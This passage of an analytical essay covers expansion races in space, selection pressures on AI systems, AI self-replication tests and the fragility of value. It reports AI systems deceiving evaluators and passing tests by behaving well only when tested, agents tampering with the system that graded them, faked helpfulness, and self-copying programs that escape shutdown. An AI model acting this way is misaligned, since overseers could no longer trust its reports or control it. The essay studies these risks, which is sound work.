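In 2012 Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued that settlers who care about more than expansion could do even better. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians stopped to build a good society at every star, the Locusts would overtake them and get nearly everything.

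Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians should expand first and turn to making good lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies they can. Until then, their probes would copy themselves and move on just as Locust probes do. If the two sides were equally matched, each would end up with about half of the reachable resources. If they split the resources without waste, the outcome could be half as good as a future in which the Eudaimonians had everything.

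The plan depends on how much the Eudaimonians' purpose slows them down. Any probe that can build an industry at an unfamiliar star needs an AI system and a vast store of technical and astronomical information. Instructions about what to do after the race might increase that data by one part in a billion, or less if they only told the probe to obey later orders. Data would also be a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman suggests that the loss of speed might be one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled ten billion light years. Luck, such as the spacing of stars or a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more.

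This works only if the race has an end, which it does because the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go. A small difference in speed therefore has limited time to add up. Without that limit, the same tiny handicap would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind over a trillion trillion light years, and the Locusts could surround them.

The probes also have to keep their purpose throughout the race, and Shulman expects redundant copies and error correction to ensure that they do. And the galaxies they win have to be safe from attack. If the Locusts could easily invade, the Eudaimonians would have to keep building weapons and might never get to use their resources for anything else.

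Finally, the argument works only if the resources burned for speed are small compared with what the winners keep. Shulman accepts that both sides might burn resources to go faster, for instance by building huge telescopes or lasers to help the probes at the front. The Eudaimonians would do this only while it increased the total they could eventually use. As unclaimed space ran out, extra speed would gain them less, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

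### The price of speed

Accelerating a mass m to speed v takes kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The mass itself contains energy mc², so a figure of 6.1 means that a one-tonne probe needs as much energy as 6.1 tonnes of matter contain. The third column of this table includes the fuel a probe needs to stop, calculated for a perfect rocket that turns that fuel entirely into light. The last column does not account for the expansion of space.

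| Speed | Kinetic energy, in units of mc² | Launch energy per unit of payload, with fuel to stop | Delay behind light over a billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 5.6 | 111 million years |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 86 | 10 million years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 955 | 1 million years |

Increasing a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed multiplies its kinetic energy by 3.5. If the probe has to carry fuel for braking, the launch energy increases by a factor of 11. A competitor might still choose the faster probe, because it would reach a galaxy a billion light years away nine million years earlier and could claim that galaxy first.

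The settlers as a whole gain very little from the extra speed. The distance a probe can eventually reach is proportional to the speed it maintains, so going from 0.99c to 0.999c adds only about 3% to the reachable volume. Racers who spend resources on going faster are mostly taking galaxies from each other. On a five-light-year trip, the same increase saves 17 days, which hardly matters if the colony then spends 40 years building the next probes.

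Even the energy-intensive version would use little of a star's energy. With a perfect launcher and rocket, sending a 500-tonne payload at 0.999c to each of the 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest plan would take about 15 years of the Sun's output, or about three billionths of the energy the Sun will give off over the next five billion years. If poor engines and lost probes raised the energy needed a millionfold, the project would still use only about 0.3% of that five-billion-year total, though finishing it quickly would require the output of many stars.

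*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) studies the limits on speed in more detail. At high speeds, the thin gas between stars hits a probe like a beam of radiation. A solid cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A long, thin probe could go faster, up to about 99.995%. Dust gives racers a reason to build heavier probes, which can survive harder impacts but take more energy to accelerate.

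Settlers could collect the energy for higher speeds from a surprisingly small region of space. The energy needed grows roughly in proportion to γ, while the resources in a region grow with the cube of its radius. One solar system has enough resources to reach γ = 2, and reaching γ = 100 million would require a region only about 464 times as wide as the one needed for γ = 2. Sandberg concludes that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with those in the space settlers could reach.

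A small advantage in wealth could still decide the whole race when probes travel below the speed limit. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send equally heavy probes to all the same destinations slightly faster and claim everything first. Shulman's two civilisations are less exposed to this because they start from different places, so each begins closer to some of the targets.

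A poorer group might still win by surprise, or by gathering resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group that sets off directly at 0.83c reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. A rival limited to 0.55c would need 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby space and uses the resources there to launch a faster probe, it can arrive after 214 years. This works only if it spends more than seven years and less than forty gathering resources. Settling nearby before going far is therefore sometimes the winning strategy, and the Eudaimonians could use it as well as anyone.

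### Winning by sending more ships

Once everyone has reached the speed limit, a racer can still improve its chances by sending more probes, since an extra probe might arrive first if a competitor's fails on the way. Sandberg accepts that this kind of gamble could, in principle, use up any amount of resources.

In a recent online discussion, the computer scientist Wei Dai illustrated the problem with a simple game. Players A and B each own half a galaxy, and they compete for a second galaxy by burning part of what they own. If A burns a and B burns b, A wins a share a/(a + b) of the second galaxy and ends up with

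0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

A does best when the extra amount it would gain by burning slightly more equals the extra amount burned, which means b/(a + b)² = 1. B faces the same choice, so a = b and each burns 0.25. Together they destroy half of the first galaxy and split the second equally, although they could have had the same split without burning anything.

The game shows that a race can be very wasteful even when speed no longer matters, but the share wasted depends on the size of the prize. Under the same formula, both players would burn everything they owned if the prize were two galaxies or more. If it were a thousand galaxies, the one galaxy they burned would be only about 0.1% of the total.

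The loss would be much greater if the winners then burned each new galaxy to compete for the next. If this continued until only the outermost tenth of the final radius was left, the settlers would have burned about 73% of the volume (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). If probes flew directly from home to most of their targets, they would have few galaxies to burn on the way.

Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that nobody can build a seed that reliably and quickly crosses a million light years in one trip, so his colonists have to stop often. Armstrong and Sandberg instead assume that probes can cross up to billions of light years without stopping. Neither kind of seed exists, and which one turns out to be possible may matter more than exactly how many resources it takes to accelerate one.

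Wei Dai also quoted a much stronger claim from a language model's output, that racers would have to turn almost all the matter and energy around them into propulsion, and said it matched Wei Dai's own understanding. The argument was that the energy needed to accelerate a probe rises without limit near the speed of light. That is true, but the benefit of extra speed shrinks at the same time, so it doesn't follow that racers would burn nearly everything. Wei Dai later agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive and turned to the possibility of sending more ships.

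Another participant, apparently Toby Ord, once thought that an uncoordinated race would probably waste most of the galaxy's resources, but had lowered that estimate to about 30%. One reason was that a star's energy is hard to use quickly. Racers who captured all of a star's light for 40 years would get less than a hundred-millionth of what it gives off over five billion years.

Wei Dai suggested that advanced settlers might use small black holes to turn matter directly into radiation, which would remove this limit and let them burn far more during the race. The participant, probably Ord, still thought an extremely wasteful race was plausible, and saw no strong argument yet on either side. That seems fair, although the case for great waste from speed alone is now weak.

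### Can good values copy a winning strategy?

Shulman's plan is an early version of an argument that Paul Christiano (2019) later named in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a guaranteed way to win, the first player could make any move and then use that same method. They can't both win, so the second player has no such method.

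Christiano was mainly concerned with people competing against AI systems that don't share their aims. If an AI can gain lasting influence by some method, people with similar resources and their own AI might be able to use an equivalent method and decide later what to do with the influence. In a space race, however, it may be too late to copy a rival once it has left. The Eudaimonians would have to know the best strategy before the fastest probes left.

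Christiano allows that people may lose ground because they care less about the distant future. For example, people who spend half their wealth on present needs have half as much left to compete with. He regards this as a one-time disadvantage, since the remaining half could grow as fast as anyone else's. Wei Dai objects that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's value. People might also fail to compete at all, or give their resources to an AI without properly checking its aims.

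An AI that does only what its owner understands and approves of may also be unable to copy a strategy that is too complicated for the owner to follow. Christiano answers that people can ask for something broad, such as influence they can use later, and leave the AI to work out how to get it while keeping them in control. This would help if the AI understood what they meant by control, but control is one of the hardest things for people to specify.

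Threats are also hard to copy. In a contest that could leave both sides worse off, an agent willing to risk ruining everything can demand concessions from one that is not. They may reach a deal and avoid damage, but the more cautious agent still gets less. It could make the same threat, but its rival might not believe it.

In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith describes Locusts that would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximiser would consider this a waste. The Locusts have nothing to gain from a deal to slow down, so nobody could persuade them to accept one.

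Physics limits this advantage. Going from 0.99c to 0.9999c raises the speed by only 1% but takes more than eleven times the kinetic energy, and another 1% would exceed the speed of light. A Locust willing to burn everything may therefore gain little speed over a Eudaimonian who burns only enough to get close to the limit. But it might still gain by launching more probes, or by building more weapons than a rival who wanted to save something for later.

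Carlsmith lists other ways values could be a handicap. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that good agents refuse to cause. It may be easier to persuade people to adopt some values than others. Agents that don't mind if their successors want different things also don't need to use resources to prevent such changes. Carlsmith warns against relying on the recent success of liberal societies, because a century of history covers only a few of the possible political systems.

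As Carlsmith acknowledges, this makes the assumption easy to refute if the critic may choose any rival, because someone can invent an opponent with an advantage over almost any set of good values. But that opponent also has to arise and become powerful enough to use its advantage. Real competitors might have moral limits or vulnerable dependants of their own, so they could face some of the same handicaps.

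### Costs, defence and patience

Good values can put settlers at very little disadvantage in a race to expand if those values only require action later. The disadvantage is greater if the values affect what settlers do during the race. For example, settlers who refuse to dismantle a planet with living things on it give up its resources. Carrying biological humans would require much heavier and more fragile ships than sending a machine with instructions to create people on arrival.

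Settlers may lose little by taking time to think at first, because those who expect better engines can wait for them and still arrive sooner. Over a billion light years, a wait of up to nine million years would be worthwhile if it raised their speed from 0.99c to 0.999c. Once technology stops improving, waiting only delays arrival. If two groups start from the same solar system at the same top speed, even a short delay by one could let the other arrive first almost everywhere. Settlers who want to decide carefully what they value would therefore do best to think before anyone is ready to launch, or to agree that nobody will leave early.

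If settlers can't defend what they claim, winning the race won't help for long. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe, partly because defenders could destroy them before an invader took them, leaving the invader with nothing. This would not deter an attacker who only wanted the defenders gone, and a Locust might care little about losing the resources.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and so estimated that unrestrained Locusts would destroy about 20% of the future's value on average. This estimate assumes they would destroy nearly all of it if defence failed and almost none if it held. The commenter also mentioned vacuum decay, a speculative physical process that could destroy everything and that a small group might be able to start without invading or outrunning anyone.

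*Space settlement and the time of perils* notes that geographical barriers such as the Amazon may have helped keep peace in South America, and that distance could do the same for settlements in space. But a dangerous AI program or ideology could be transmitted to them at the speed of light, so a colony might survive every physical attack and still stop being Eudaimonian.

Insecurity would also encourage settlers to use their resources quickly, before someone stole them. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources before the universe has cooled could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. If that is even roughly right, using them early could waste far more than the fuel burned in the race.

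In Hanson's 1998 model, selection at the expanding front favours colonists who value returns in the distant future as much as immediate ones, provided the returns keep up with the front. A lineage that spent its resources on short-term pleasure would fall behind. But selection doesn't favour a plan to stop and enjoy the resources after the race, so only accurate copying can protect that plan.

Long direct flights help because they involve fewer rounds of copying. Settlers may still want to stop sometimes, because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe. Sandberg reports that stopping once every billion years to regain speed would let a probe launched at 0.5c reach 86% farther. Even with those stops, settlers would go through far fewer generations than Hanson's colonists would need.

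When Shulman published the argument, Hanson replied that it could work if the patient settlers controlled a large part of the original frontier, but that it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person that patient. This is a good reply if the probe only has to preserve and follow a fixed instruction, but it is less reassuring if the probe carries minds that keep learning and can revise their own goals. Error correction would preserve the instruction without making those minds want to follow it.

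## AI programs as replicators

People copy AI programs every day, though nobody has built a self-copying probe. Companies run many copies of the same chatbot at once, and anyone can download a free model and pass it on. A useful model causes people to copy it, which is enough to make it a replicator. How selection could shape such programs depends on which part of them counts as the copy.

### The unit of copying

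One candidate for a replicator is a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that encode most of what the model can do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion weights. Models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Small models may have only a few billion weights, and once a developer publishes those weights, no company controls where the models run.

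A much smaller candidate replicator is the set of instructions that turns a general model into a particular agent. The forum post *Personality self replicators* points out that text files of about 50 kilobytes define agents built with a framework called OpenClaw. A model with five trillion weights at two bytes each would be 200 million times larger. In principle any capable model could run the files, so such an agent could copy itself without copying a model. Like a virus, it would have very low closure, and its behaviour might change whenever a different model ran it.

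The third candidate is a design that companies keep reproducing because it sells. A developer training a new version of a successful product reuses much of the old data, methods and intended behaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats a model family as a lineage in this sense. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which lasts a few months to a year. A lineage's offspring are the copies that its earnings pay for in the next cycle.

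Selection can act on all of these. People modify published weights, and other people download the versions they like best. Instruction files are even easier to change, because anyone who can edit a sentence can produce a variant. Variants that persuade people to share them will spread. Companies vary their designs on purpose, and they can afford the most computers for the designs that earn the most money.

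Weights and instruction files could spread without permission, but a commercial design can also spread within the rules because its owners copy it, much as farmers sow the wheat that yielded best last year. Such a design could come to run on most of the world's computers.

### Wild or domesticated

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection among AI systems would make them selfish. His paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. AI generations are short, so new traits could build up quickly. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or returned favours, which support kindness among animals, would protect people from far more capable AI systems.

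Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In typical Darwinian evolution, parents pass small random changes to their offspring. AI developers instead make large, deliberate changes and borrow good ideas from competitors, so traits soon spread from one lineage to another.

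Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and they can choose docile ones. A poodle's genes are "selfish" in the technical sense that they have spread, but this doesn't make poodles selfish. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make superintelligent AI systems very dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision.

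The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison between AI systems and domesticated animals too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections. One objection is that farmers select cattle for traits such as milk, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. That is good evidence that skill can grow without a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so people's ability to control one has never been tested.

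Another objection is that developers don't control all the breeding. Users, hobbyists and criminals can modify published models, and some of them will select for addictiveness or the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders, and that people's varied tastes also produced many kinds of dog. He compares addictive AI to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive for profit. He is right that human intentions explain such harms better than blind evolution does, but a program bred to spread would still spread, whatever the breeder's reasons.

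The dispute matters most for deception. Boudry thinks current models often seem deceptive because they continue whatever story they are given, including stories about rogue AI. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's fitness. But this applies only to deception that developers notice. A dog breeder can see which puppies bite, but AI developers rely largely on tests, and a model that behaves well only during tests will still pass them.

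### Selection on a tree of designs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows how this could go wrong even if people keep control of the breeding. In it, Kenneth Harris of University College London models AI systems that design their own successors. Anthropic has warned that AI systems could soon design and train more capable successors on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

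In Harris's model, people can't choose what a system designs, but they decide how much computing power its successors get. That amount is the system's fitness. The possible designs form a branching tree in which no design appears twice. Each step may produce something very unlike its parent, whereas mutations in nature are small and can reverse.

Fitness need not rise on such a tree. If each design can produce only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, there are no alternatives to select among and fitness can fall towards zero. With exact copying, the second term of the Price equation would be zero and selection could never lower average fitness, but redesign removes that guarantee.

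A small tree with made-up numbers shows what matters instead. In it, a first system designs two successors, A and B, each starting with one unit of computing power. A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of only 1. B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The table also shows what happens if a tenth of each design's offspring are "locked" copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only copies of themselves.

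| Generation | A's line, no locking | B's line, no locking | Average fitness, no locking | Average fitness, with locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 1.99 | 2.93 |

Without locking, A's line stops growing after one generation, while B's doubles every generation from then on and makes up more than 99% of the total by the tenth. Average fitness first falls, then climbs back towards 2 rather than 3, because A's descendants lost whatever made A so successful.

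Harris measures long-run success with a "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a design's lineage multiplies per generation over a very long time. The average is geometric, so it reflects compound growth. Design A has an exponent of 1 and design B has an exponent of 2, although A's own fitness is three times B's. A descendant's exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects the best its descendants can do.

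Locking changes the winner from B to A. A leaves 0.3 units of locked copies in the first generation, and these triple every generation. They overtake B's line in the fourth generation and make up about 93% of the total by the tenth. Harris proves more generally that if every design has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness of any reachable design. A developer that kept good old versions in service alongside their successors would be doing something similar to locking.

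The systems with the highest fitness are not necessarily the ones people want. Suppose people allocate computing power by judging how useful each system is. A system can then gain fitness by being more able, and also by making evaluators think it is better than it is. If ability can add at most 10 points of fitness and deception at most 3, a population can reach the maximum of 13 only by maximising both. A fully able but honest line would have a fitness of 10, so an equally able line that also deceived as much as possible would grow by a factor of 1.3 relative to it each generation. If the two started at the same size, the deceptive line would be about 14 times as large after ten generations. This could happen without anyone wanting deceptive systems and without the systems planning it.

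The result depends on the assumptions that deception and ability add together and that designs inherit them independently. If deceiving people took effort away from a system's real work, the outcome would depend on which was rewarded more. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective automated tests, which would remove the reward for fooling people, though systems could still cheat on the tests. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

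A population of AI programs with high average fitness might still be unsafe if a single badly behaved program could cause a catastrophe. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of their code. Boudry and Friederich emphasise this kind of sharing between lineages, so real AI development may be less tree-like than his model. His point about deception depends less on the tree structure, because evaluators who reward appearances will favour programs that look good however designs spread.

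### When selection favours helping people

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. Lo and Zhao examine whether such dependence would lead to kind treatment. In their model, each copy of an AI system either uses a share c of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all its resources to replicate. They call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed, whatever the copy's goals.

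Even when AI systems depend on people, helpful lineages gain an advantage only if people treat them better than the rest. If helpful systems make people richer, and people then support all AI systems equally, the selfish ones get the same benefit without contributing.

People could do that by rewarding helpful copies in normal times. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours helping all the time if the extra reward at least makes up for what the copies give up by helping. This resembles domestication as Boudry and Friederich describe it, and a market in which customers pay for useful products and can tell which ones are useful.

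Disasters can give a less obvious advantage to copies that help people. Copies of one system may share weights, software and power supplies, so a single failure can disable them all. Suppose such a failure happens in a fraction p of generations, no copy can recover without people, and people restore only the copies that helped. If a share f of the copies help, the best value of f follows in four steps.

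1. In a normal generation, helping slows the lineage's growth by a factor of 1 − fc.
2. In a shock, only the share f of copies survives.
3. Long-run growth therefore depends on (1 − p) × ln(1 − fc) + p × ln(f).
4. This is largest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), which simplifies to f = p/c.

If shocks hit 5% of generations and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, a lineage does best when half its copies help. Over 100 generations with five shocks, it ends up about five times as large as a lineage in which every copy helps. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times but dies out at the first shock, so helping works like insurance. Having only some copies help spreads the lineage's risk only if the copies act independently, rather than all doing the same thing at once.

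Helping people loses its value as insurance if AI systems can recover from shocks by themselves. Suppose shocks hit 2% of generations and helping takes 10% of resources. A lineage that depends entirely on people to recover does best when 20% of its members help them. That share falls to zero once the lineage's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide. People's help may still be much larger, but it then adds too little to justify the resources needed to secure it.

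Human mistakes have a similar effect. With the same figures and no self-recovery, selection favours no helping at all unless people choose correctly between helpful and selfish copies more than about 86% of the time. If people can restore only a limited number of copies, each copy's chance of rescue shrinks as the AI population grows. If a lineage can grow without human help, selection will therefore eventually stop favouring copies that help people.

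People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao treat willingness to check as an inherited trait, which selection removes when those who check gain nothing extra. This is one of the less convincing parts of the model, because governments can use taxes to pay inspectors, whether or not people inherit a willingness to check. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complicated.

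AI systems might also help people too little for them to survive. In one set of simulations, AI systems could recover without people, and every run began in the same state but had different random shocks. Helpful behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. In the others, the AI population could grow too quickly for the human population, and the help it attracted, to catch up. The model assumes that selfish AI activity shrinks the human population, so it can't show that this would happen. In the model, AI systems that can't recover by themselves cannot drive human numbers to zero, because their own numbers collapse as people become unable to restore them.

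Finally, Lo and Zhao consider people who limit the replication of any system they judge selfish. In one example, helping takes 10% of a system's resources, faking it takes 15%, and the judges are wrong 10% of the time. If the penalty removes less than about 12% of a selfish system's copies, systems that ignore it replicate most. Between 12% and 56%, helpful systems do. Above 56%, fakers do, because judges sometimes punish honest systems by mistake, while Lo and Zhao assume that a successful fake is never caught. A harsher penalty can therefore make the population appear to behave better when it is actually behaving worse.

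Good behaviour established in this way may not last once the controls end. If helping takes 5% of resources and brings no special treatment afterwards, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the numbers they depend on.

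### How well AI systems can copy themselves

These models assume that copying happens, but researchers have also tested whether AI systems can copy themselves unaided. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests developed at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that five leading AI models posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. The institute cautioned that a model that passed every component test might still fail to put the steps together.

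Some AI systems have replicated themselves in tests. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that the success rate on one complete test rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months for Anthropic's leading models, and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that models small enough to run without a data centre could complete many of the steps needed to copy themselves but made mistakes when combining them. Some larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match that ability by the end of 2026, and think small self-copying programs may be possible soon afterwards. They estimate that the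 number of copies would double over a period of days, and they think such a program would be hard to shut down because it would have no central off switch.

Nolan reports that the software executive Gregory Kurtzer wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers had instructed the programs to spread and had removed obstacles that a real program would face. His objection is fair if the tests are taken to show what would happen outside a laboratory, and the tests give no evidence that a model would start copying itself uninstructed. The objection is weaker against the forecast, which rests mainly on how fast small models are improving. Anyone who wanted to release such a program could also instruct it to spread.

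### From a pest to a process that takes over

A doubling time of days is much shorter than the year or so that a fully automated factory might need. If copies doubled every three days, one would become a million in two months and more than 8 billion in just over three. But the program would probably run short of usable devices long before then. Removal would also slow growth from the start. At that copying rate, the population would shrink if people or security software removed the average copy within about 4.3 days.

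Complete removal would be much harder. Müller and his colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to destroy an evolving program would select for copies that survive them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and notes that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. Anthropic recommends making devices more secure but also preparing for a world in which such programs are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

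A program can persist for years without evolving. Evolution requires variation that copies inherit, and software usually copies weights exactly. A cheap device that can barely run a model probably can't retrain one. Boudry and Friederich cite most computer viruses as examples of things that multiply without varying. But AI programs can also pass on changes through notes. Nolan reports that when Anthropic's small models left notes for later copies, success at one task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This result doesn't show that such changes could build up into very different abilities.

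An escaped program would also start with the behaviour its developers had trained into it. A commenter on Boudry's post points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. A feral AI might be similarly tame at first. But as with a replicator's instruction to stop, selection would preserve that tameness only if it helped the program spread.

A larger gap is that a program running on household devices relies on people to make the devices, connect them and supply the electricity. It resembles the lineages in Lo and Zhao's model that can't recover without people, and if it wrecked the economy, it would cut off its own supply of devices and power. To fill even the Earth, it would need control of mines, chip factories and power stations. Its growth would then depend on how fast it could build more of them, however quickly the software could copy itself.

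A feral AI would also have to stay ahead of everyone trying to stop it. Boudry compares feral AI to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe. Defenders would have AI systems too, and probably larger ones. He thinks a feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond, and he finds this implausible because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with parasites works for a program that needs human industry, but it is much less reassuring about one that has acquired its own. Boudry acknowledges that humans, with their unusual intelligence, drove several large animal species to extinction.

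A pest that doubles every few days could therefore do a lot of damage without coming close to taking over the future. Commercial AI designs already have much of what such a pest lacks. Their developers produce inherited variation on purpose, other companies build chips and data centres for them, and people respond to their growth by investing more money. But these designs are not yet independent, because their owners can stop running them and they can't repair or replace their own hardware. If AI systems came to do that work, a successful design could keep spreading even after it stopped being useful to people.

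## Whether such a future would be bad, and for whom

Suppose a self-copying machine, an agent with a fixed goal or a competition that nobody controls has taken over most of the resources within reach, and nothing can dislodge it. The third premise in the case for concern is that humans would not want the result. Whether that is true depends largely on what the process makes.

Three imagined worlds show the range:

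- In the copy world, machines have turned all the matter they could reach into more machines. None of them is conscious, and they do nothing except copy themselves.
- In the empty economy, programs trade, design engines and prove theorems, but none of them feels anything. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers would produce a world like this.
- In the alien civilisation, conscious minds live among the stars and care about things that mean nothing to people, such as setting iron rods at exact distances from one another.

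Any of these futures could begin with the deaths of everyone on Earth, which would be terrible whatever came afterwards, or could arise far away and leave people alone. To compare the futures themselves, it helps to set the killing aside at first and ask what the resources achieve in each.

### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that almost all such futures would be worthless. It has five steps:

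1. People value many things that don't reduce to one another, such as novelty, contact with reality and conscious experience.
2. Some of these are essential, so that without one of them the rest is worth almost nothing.
3. An agent that doesn't value something has no reason to spend resources on it for its own sake.
4. Most possible minds lack at least one of the essential values, because human values came from one particular evolutionary history.
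5. A future that such a mind controls will therefore contain almost nothing of worth.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second step by removing one value at a time. A mind without boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery, but didn't care whether it had discovered anything, would just give itself the feeling. A mind that valued everything except experience would make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, much like the empty economy. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible.

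An intelligent mind could learn without getting bored the way people do, because learning takes only a limited amount of novelty. An agent with a thousand days to fill might spend fifty of them trying different activities and the other 950 repeating the best one. People want variety even when they have nothing left to learn from it, which Yudkowsky thinks is a quirk of human evolution.

One objection is that this concern is parochial, and that strange minds could find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky agrees that they could. If things go well, he expects a galaxy of beings whose pleasures no human could understand, but he claims that such a galaxy won't come about by accident. The wish for a diverse and surprising universe is itself a human value that a paperclip maximiser doesn't share.

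The loss from leaving out one value depends on how the values combine. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources between joy, j, and novelty, n, and the true value of the result is j × n. The best split is 50 each, which gives 2,500. An agent that gives joy too much weight, by maximising j² × n, puts about 67 units into joy and 33 into novelty, which gives about 2,222, or 89% of the best. An agent that cares only about joy puts all 100 units into it, which gives zero.

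If the true value were joy plus novelty (j + n), however, an agent that cared only about joy would do as well as any other. So Yudkowsky's argument requires essential values to multiply rather than add. That seems right for consciousness on most views, since joy that nobody feels isn't joy. It is less clear for novelty, because many people would say endlessly repeated bliss is worth something.

The post *On the fragility of values* shows that adding an aim can be much safer than leaving one out. Let U measure everything people value, and let W be an extra aim worth between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises U + W could always choose the future that is best according to U. Any other choice can gain at most one point of W, so the agent will give up at most one point of U for it. If one point is a small amount, the future will still be good. The post concludes that values are fragile while someone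 is defining them but fairly robust afterwards.

Carlsmith cites a related objection from the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific kinds of small difference. Deleting consciousness from a list of values is a small edit that would hugely change the resulting world. Showing that *any* small error is ruinous would require a more general argument. Carlsmith sketches one, based on how hard a powerful agent searches. Two measures of value may agree about every ordinary case but disagree when an agent searches a vast number of strange possibilities for the one with the highest score. Software that recognises faces well in photographs, for example, can give a high score to a pattern of static.

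But this general argument would also apply to most people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with repeated bliss or life in an experience machine, both of which Yudkowsky uses as examples of ruin. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure might differ slightly about which pleasure is best, and each would then regard the other's perfect universe as nearly worthless. Taken to its conclusion, the reasoning implies that people can't trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that changes their mind.

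Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, either human values converge on reflection, which nobody has shown, or a future can be good even if the values shaping it differ somewhat from one's own. If it can be good despite some differences between people, it might also be good despite some differences between people and machines. The fragility argument is therefore convincing about the copy world and, for anyone who thinks experience is essential to value, the empty economy, but it doesn't settle how valuable the alien civilisation would be.

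### How small is the target?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse revived the question in 2025 in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They ask what share of possible futures comes close to the best that humanity could achieve. On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go has a value of 1. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great" and one worth more than 0.9 a "eutopia".

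These numbers stand for gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best outcome and extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this makes their conclusion sound odd. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth and beyond. If it falls short of 0.5, the coin toss is better than being certain of getting it. (They add that taking such a gamble might still be wrong.)

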